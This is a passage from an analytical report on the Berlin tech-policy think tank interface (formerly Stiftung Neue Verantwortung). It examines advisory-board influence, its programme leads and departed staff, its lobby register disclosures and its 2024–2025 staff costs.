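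A funder with a seat could hear about plans early, comment on them before other funders could, and use what it learned when deciding on the next grant. There is no evidence that any of the three did so. The size of their grants would probably get Mercator or Luminate a meeting with Wohlfarth even without a seat, so the seats add a channel for influence but matter less than the money. People who fund technology policy also know the field, which is a good reason to ask for their advice.

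Klaus Landefeld's seat raises the opposite problem, possible influence without payment. His association, eco, represents internet companies, whose business depends on rules for platforms, surveillance and cybersecurity, and interface advises governments on all three. eco does not appear among the funders for 2024 or 2026, so the seat breaks no rule. But the ban on money from affected companies is meant to keep their interests away from interface's work, and the seat gives their association access that the companies could not get by donating.

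interface can answer that it deliberately works with experts from all sectors. In its independence policy it promises an environment in which "no single viewpoint prevails". Landefeld is one of ten, alongside academics and digital-rights advocates, and criticism from industry can expose mistakes before a paper reaches a ministry. That is a reasonable defence of the seat. It would be stronger if interface published what its advisers see before publication and when they must stay out of a discussion.

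## Staff who shaped the organisation

Wohlfarth manages interface, but politicians and journalists mostly deal with the programme leads, one level below her. They direct the research in their field, testify at hearings and give interviews. They have no seat on the management board. None was among the association members listed in March 2026, so they have no vote on who runs the association. Their influence comes from expertise and contacts that interface would find hard to replace.

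### Programme leads in 2026

Only three of the five research programmes had a named lead in the latest known copies of their web pages:

| Programme | Lead | Other staff | Date of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Sven Herpig (emerging threats), Christina Rupp (international policy) | Helene Pleil | November 2026 |
| Digital rights, surveillance and democracy | Thorsten Wetzling | None | August 2026 |
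| Global chip industry | Julia Christina Hess | None | June 2026 |
| AI | None | Nicole Lemke, Catherine Schneider, James Besse, a student assistant | November 2026 |
| Platform regulation | None | Lena-Maria Böswald, Jessica Galissaire | October 2026 |

All four leads worked for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in April 2024, when its *Experts* page listed Wohlfarth and eleven others. Herpig was already a director, and Wetzling already worked on digital rights, though the page listed no title for him. Rupp and Hess were project managers and have since become leads. The other six researchers in the table were not on the 2024 page.

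The two programmes without a lead are also the ones where the whole team is new since that list. interface's *Artificial Intelligence* and *Strengthening the Digital Public Sphere and Platform Regulation* pages don't explain who sets priorities in either programme. The senior researchers may share the job, or they may report directly to Wohlfarth, which would make the organisation even more dependent on her.

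### Herpig and Wetzling

Herpig is the most senior lead, at least by title, since he also advises the executive director. According to interface's profile *Dr. Sven Herpig* (copy from December 2026), he worked on IT security at the Foreign Office and then became deputy head of a unit at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency. He now studies Chinese cyber threats and the use of AI agents in cyber campaigns. He has testified before several Bundestag committees, gave the keynote at the G7 digital ministers' meeting in 2022 and writes a column for a cybersecurity newsletter from the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*.

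He also sits on many outside bodies. He represents civil society on the National Cybersecurity Council, the only membership that interface declares in the lobby register. He advises the BSI on its annual congress, and from 2020 to 2023 he belonged to a working group of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In March 2025 interface sent members of parliament a paper calling for an overhaul of ENISA's strategy and tasks. Herpig's time in the working group may have informed that criticism.

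One of Herpig's seats is in the cybersecurity working group of the CDU's economic council, a business association close to the Christian Democrats. interface describes itself as unaffiliated with any party. His membership doesn't contradict that, but his profile lists no similar group close to another party.

interface's *Cybersecurity* page sets out rules for the team's public appearances. The team generally refuses to join all-male panels and takes no domestic flights. It usually speaks without a fee at political, academic and civil society events, but private-sector hosts must pay or donate to interface. That is a further way for company money to reach the organisation, though the sums are probably small.

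Wetzling works on how democracies can control their intelligence services. He and Corbinian Ruckerbauer have recently worked on intelligence services' purchases of personal data that apps and advertisers trade commercially. In May 2026 interface sent a 97-page paper on this subject to members of parliament, the Chancellery and the interior ministry. The paper argued that Europe lacks an adequate legal framework for these purchases and that oversight bodies need new powers.

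Ruckerbauer was a project manager in the programme in April 2024 but does not appear in the August 2026 copy. His absence alone does not show that he has left.

### Kleinhans, Hess and the chip programme

Jan-Peter Kleinhans did much to bring SNV into semiconductor policy. He joined in 2014 to study why the market produced so few trustworthy internet-connected devices, and whether standards and certification could encourage manufacturers to improve. From 2018 he worked on mobile networks, particularly 5G and whether countries could trust equipment suppliers. According to interface's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, this work led him to recognise the strategic importance of chips, and he headed the chip programme from 2020.

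A global chip shortage began the same year, and governments soon wanted advice on supply chains. In May 2022 Kleinhans spoke at a roundtable of the Dutch parliament's economic committee, and in June he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

Kleinhans's last paper in the programme, on the missing strategy behind Europe's chip ambitions, appeared on 30 July 2024. By October 2024, Hess was the only person left on Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Global Chip Dynamics* page, which was still at the old web address. Where Kleinhans went next is unclear.

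Hess joined SNV in 2019 and first researched AI and foreign policy. She wrote at least six papers on chips with Kleinhans between June 2022 and October 2023. She initially remained a senior policy researcher after Kleinhans left the programme, but by May 2026 interface's *Julia Christina Hess* profile listed her as lead. She has since presented her work to the European Parliament's industry committee.

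The programme's topics have changed too. Kleinhans wrote mainly about the role of governments, technology partnerships and China. Hess has concentrated more on the environmental impact of chip production, with a study in June 2024 and later an online tool that tracks the industry's emissions. In 2026 interface's *Global Chip Dynamics* page also featured work on the energy needs of AI data centres. The change of lead can't fully explain this shift, because Hess published the June 2024 study before Kleinhans's last paper came out.

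### Where other senior staff went

The AI programme has lost at least two senior people. Pegah Maham was SNV's project director for AI and data science when she spoke at a 2023 summit, according to DLD's *Pegah Maham*, a speaker profile from a Munich conference organiser. She was interested in how to measure and forecast progress in AI. By April 2024, SNV no longer listed her among its experts. MATS's *Pegah Maham*, a 2026 profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, places her at Google DeepMind, working on policy for the risks of the most advanced models.

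Lisa Soder was a senior policy researcher and acting head of technical AI governance. interface's *Lisa Soder* profile, still online in December 2025, describes her work on how outside auditors could check AI systems. She then joined the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. She works there on best practices for frontier developers, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. She probably moved in late 2025 or in 2026, but it could have been earlier, since organisations often leave profiles online after people have gone.

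Julian Jaursch is the notable departure in platform regulation. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's profile *Dr. Julian Jaursch* still listed him as a project director in April 2024. His main subject was the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. While the law was still a proposal, he warned in *Here's how the proposed DSA rules on platform design should be improved* (2022) that it could become a missed opportunity. By 2025 he was working on its enforcement at German and EU level, according to *Julian Jaursch*, a speaker profile from re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The profile doesn't name his employer; the description suggests a public authority, but it could also be a non-profit that monitors enforcement.

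Soder, and probably Jaursch, went to work on enforcing EU rules in their own field, while Maham went to an AI company. Heumann moved from the board to another think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation. These are too few people to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample, because former staff with prominent new jobs are easier to trace than those who went into consulting or left the field. The EU had also just adopted the DSA and the AI Act and needed people who understood them, so other think tanks with similar experts may have lost staff in the same way.

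People have also moved in the other direction. Herpig came from the federal government, and interface's head of media relations came from a consultancy that works for technology companies.

interface itself offers a way to judge such moves. It argues that the public sector lacks technical knowledge partly because companies pay technologists far more, and that industry too often fills the gap. By that standard Soder's move helps, since a regulator gained an expert. Maham's is closer to the problem that interface describes, although her job concerns safety. There is also a possible conflict of interest whenever a researcher hopes to work for a company that their think tank writes about. Nothing suggests that this affected any SNV paper. But interface's rule on affected companies deals only with their money, so it wouldn't catch a conflict of this kind.

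### Who deals with federal politics

In June 2026, interface's entry in the Bundestag lobby register listed five staff members who lobby directly: Herpig, Rupp, Wetzling, Böswald and "Julia Sieghardt Hess", who is almost certainly the chip lead. The list therefore includes all four programme leads and a senior researcher for platform regulation.

In 2025, lobbying took up 0.30 full-time equivalents. Split equally among the five, that would be about two and a half hours each in a 40-hour week. According to the entry, the work consists of answering questions from members of parliament and ministries, attending expert discussions and hearings, and submitting written statements. Staff also approach politicians on their own initiative, partly to learn what politicians need from interface's research.

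The figure probably understates how much time staff spend on political work overall. The organisation increasingly works on EU policy, but the register covers only the Bundestag and the federal government. It leaves out Hess's appearance before the European Parliament and a statement by Böswald to the state parliament of Lower Saxony. Research for a paper may not count either, even if the paper later goes to a ministry.

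None of the five is on the AI team. But in February 2026 interface sent two ministries a paper on training workers for the digital and green economy. The paper also covered Europe's supply of AI talent, one of the team's two main subjects. Perhaps the AI researchers write such papers and leave direct contact with politicians to colleagues.

The entry also lists a placement (*Hospitanz*, a guest stay) that Herpig had at the interior ministry or one of its agencies until March 2025. Disclosures like this exist so that the public can take into account moves between government and lobbying. Someone who has recently worked in a ministry may know its plans, have friends there and have adopted its view of a problem.

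The disclosure is useful here because the interior ministry is responsible for cybersecurity, Herpig's field. About six months after the placement ended, interface sent members of parliament sharp criticism of the ministry's NIS-2 bill. In March 2026 it sent the ministry recommendations on another draft, on active cyber defence, a subject Herpig has published on for years. The placement may have given him a better understanding of how the ministry works, but it didn't stop interface from criticising the ministry.

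The disclosure leaves out when the placement began, which office it was in and what Herpig did there. It also lists the ministry under a name that went out of use in 2021, probably because someone chose an outdated option on the form.

### Administration and communications

Iana Pervazova is one of several people below the board who manage the organisation rather than its research. She leads media relations and political outreach, according to interface's page *Iana Pervazova* (copy from November 2026). She came from Trilligent, a public affairs consultancy in Berlin, where she ran campaigns for technology companies and non-profits. She is not among the five lobbyists in the June register entry, although her job involves contact with policymakers across Europe. She may have started after June, or her work may not involve lobbying the federal government directly.

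Madlen Schliephake joined in 2017 to manage the office and was head of human resources in April 2024, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Madlen Schliephake*. Helen Brand took over the role as a temporary replacement in October 2024, after seven years at an investment firm for sustainable forestry and agriculture, according to interface's *Helen Brand*. It's unclear whether Brand is still in the role.

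Anna-Laura Beyer's job is closest to the association's governance. According to interface's *Anna-Laura Beyer*, she has been Wohlfarth's assistant and office manager since July 2024, and she supports committee and governance tasks. She had worked for SNV from 2010 to 2013, when the founders' fellowship programme was still running, before moving to the train manufacturer Bombardier, now part of Alstom. Because the board has only one member, somebody has to prepare meetings and keep the records, and Beyer's earlier time at SNV makes her well placed to do it.

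### Staff numbers and costs

There is no reliable current total for interface's staff. The available counts of experts are 14 in about 2016, reportedly 19 in 2021, 11 in April 2024 and 10 in 2026, not including the student assistant. The research staff appears to have shrunk since 2021, but the counts may use different definitions of "expert".

The 2026 figure is probably too low because it comes from programme pages copied between June and November, which don't cover everyone. Maria Nowicka, for instance, spoke alongside Hess at two events in May 2026 but was not on the chip team's page in June. interface also describes an in-house team of technologists, but none of the five programme pages is for that team.

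According to its accounts, interface spent 1.73 million euros on staff in 2025. Assuming a full-time employee costs between 75,000 and 90,000 euros a year including social contributions, that would pay for roughly 19 to 23 full-time jobs. This would be enough to include Wohlfarth, the administration and several researchers who are missing from the programme pages.

Staff costs were slightly higher in 2024, at 1.80 million euros. They then fell by about 4 percent, as wages and salaries dropped by about 104,000 euros while social contributions and pensions rose by 35,000. This doesn't show that people left. Vacancies, shorter hours or junior staff replacing senior ones could all lower the wage bill without a lasting cut in jobs. Other operating expenses rose by 112,000 euros in the same year, so interface may also have paid outside contractors for work that employees used to do.
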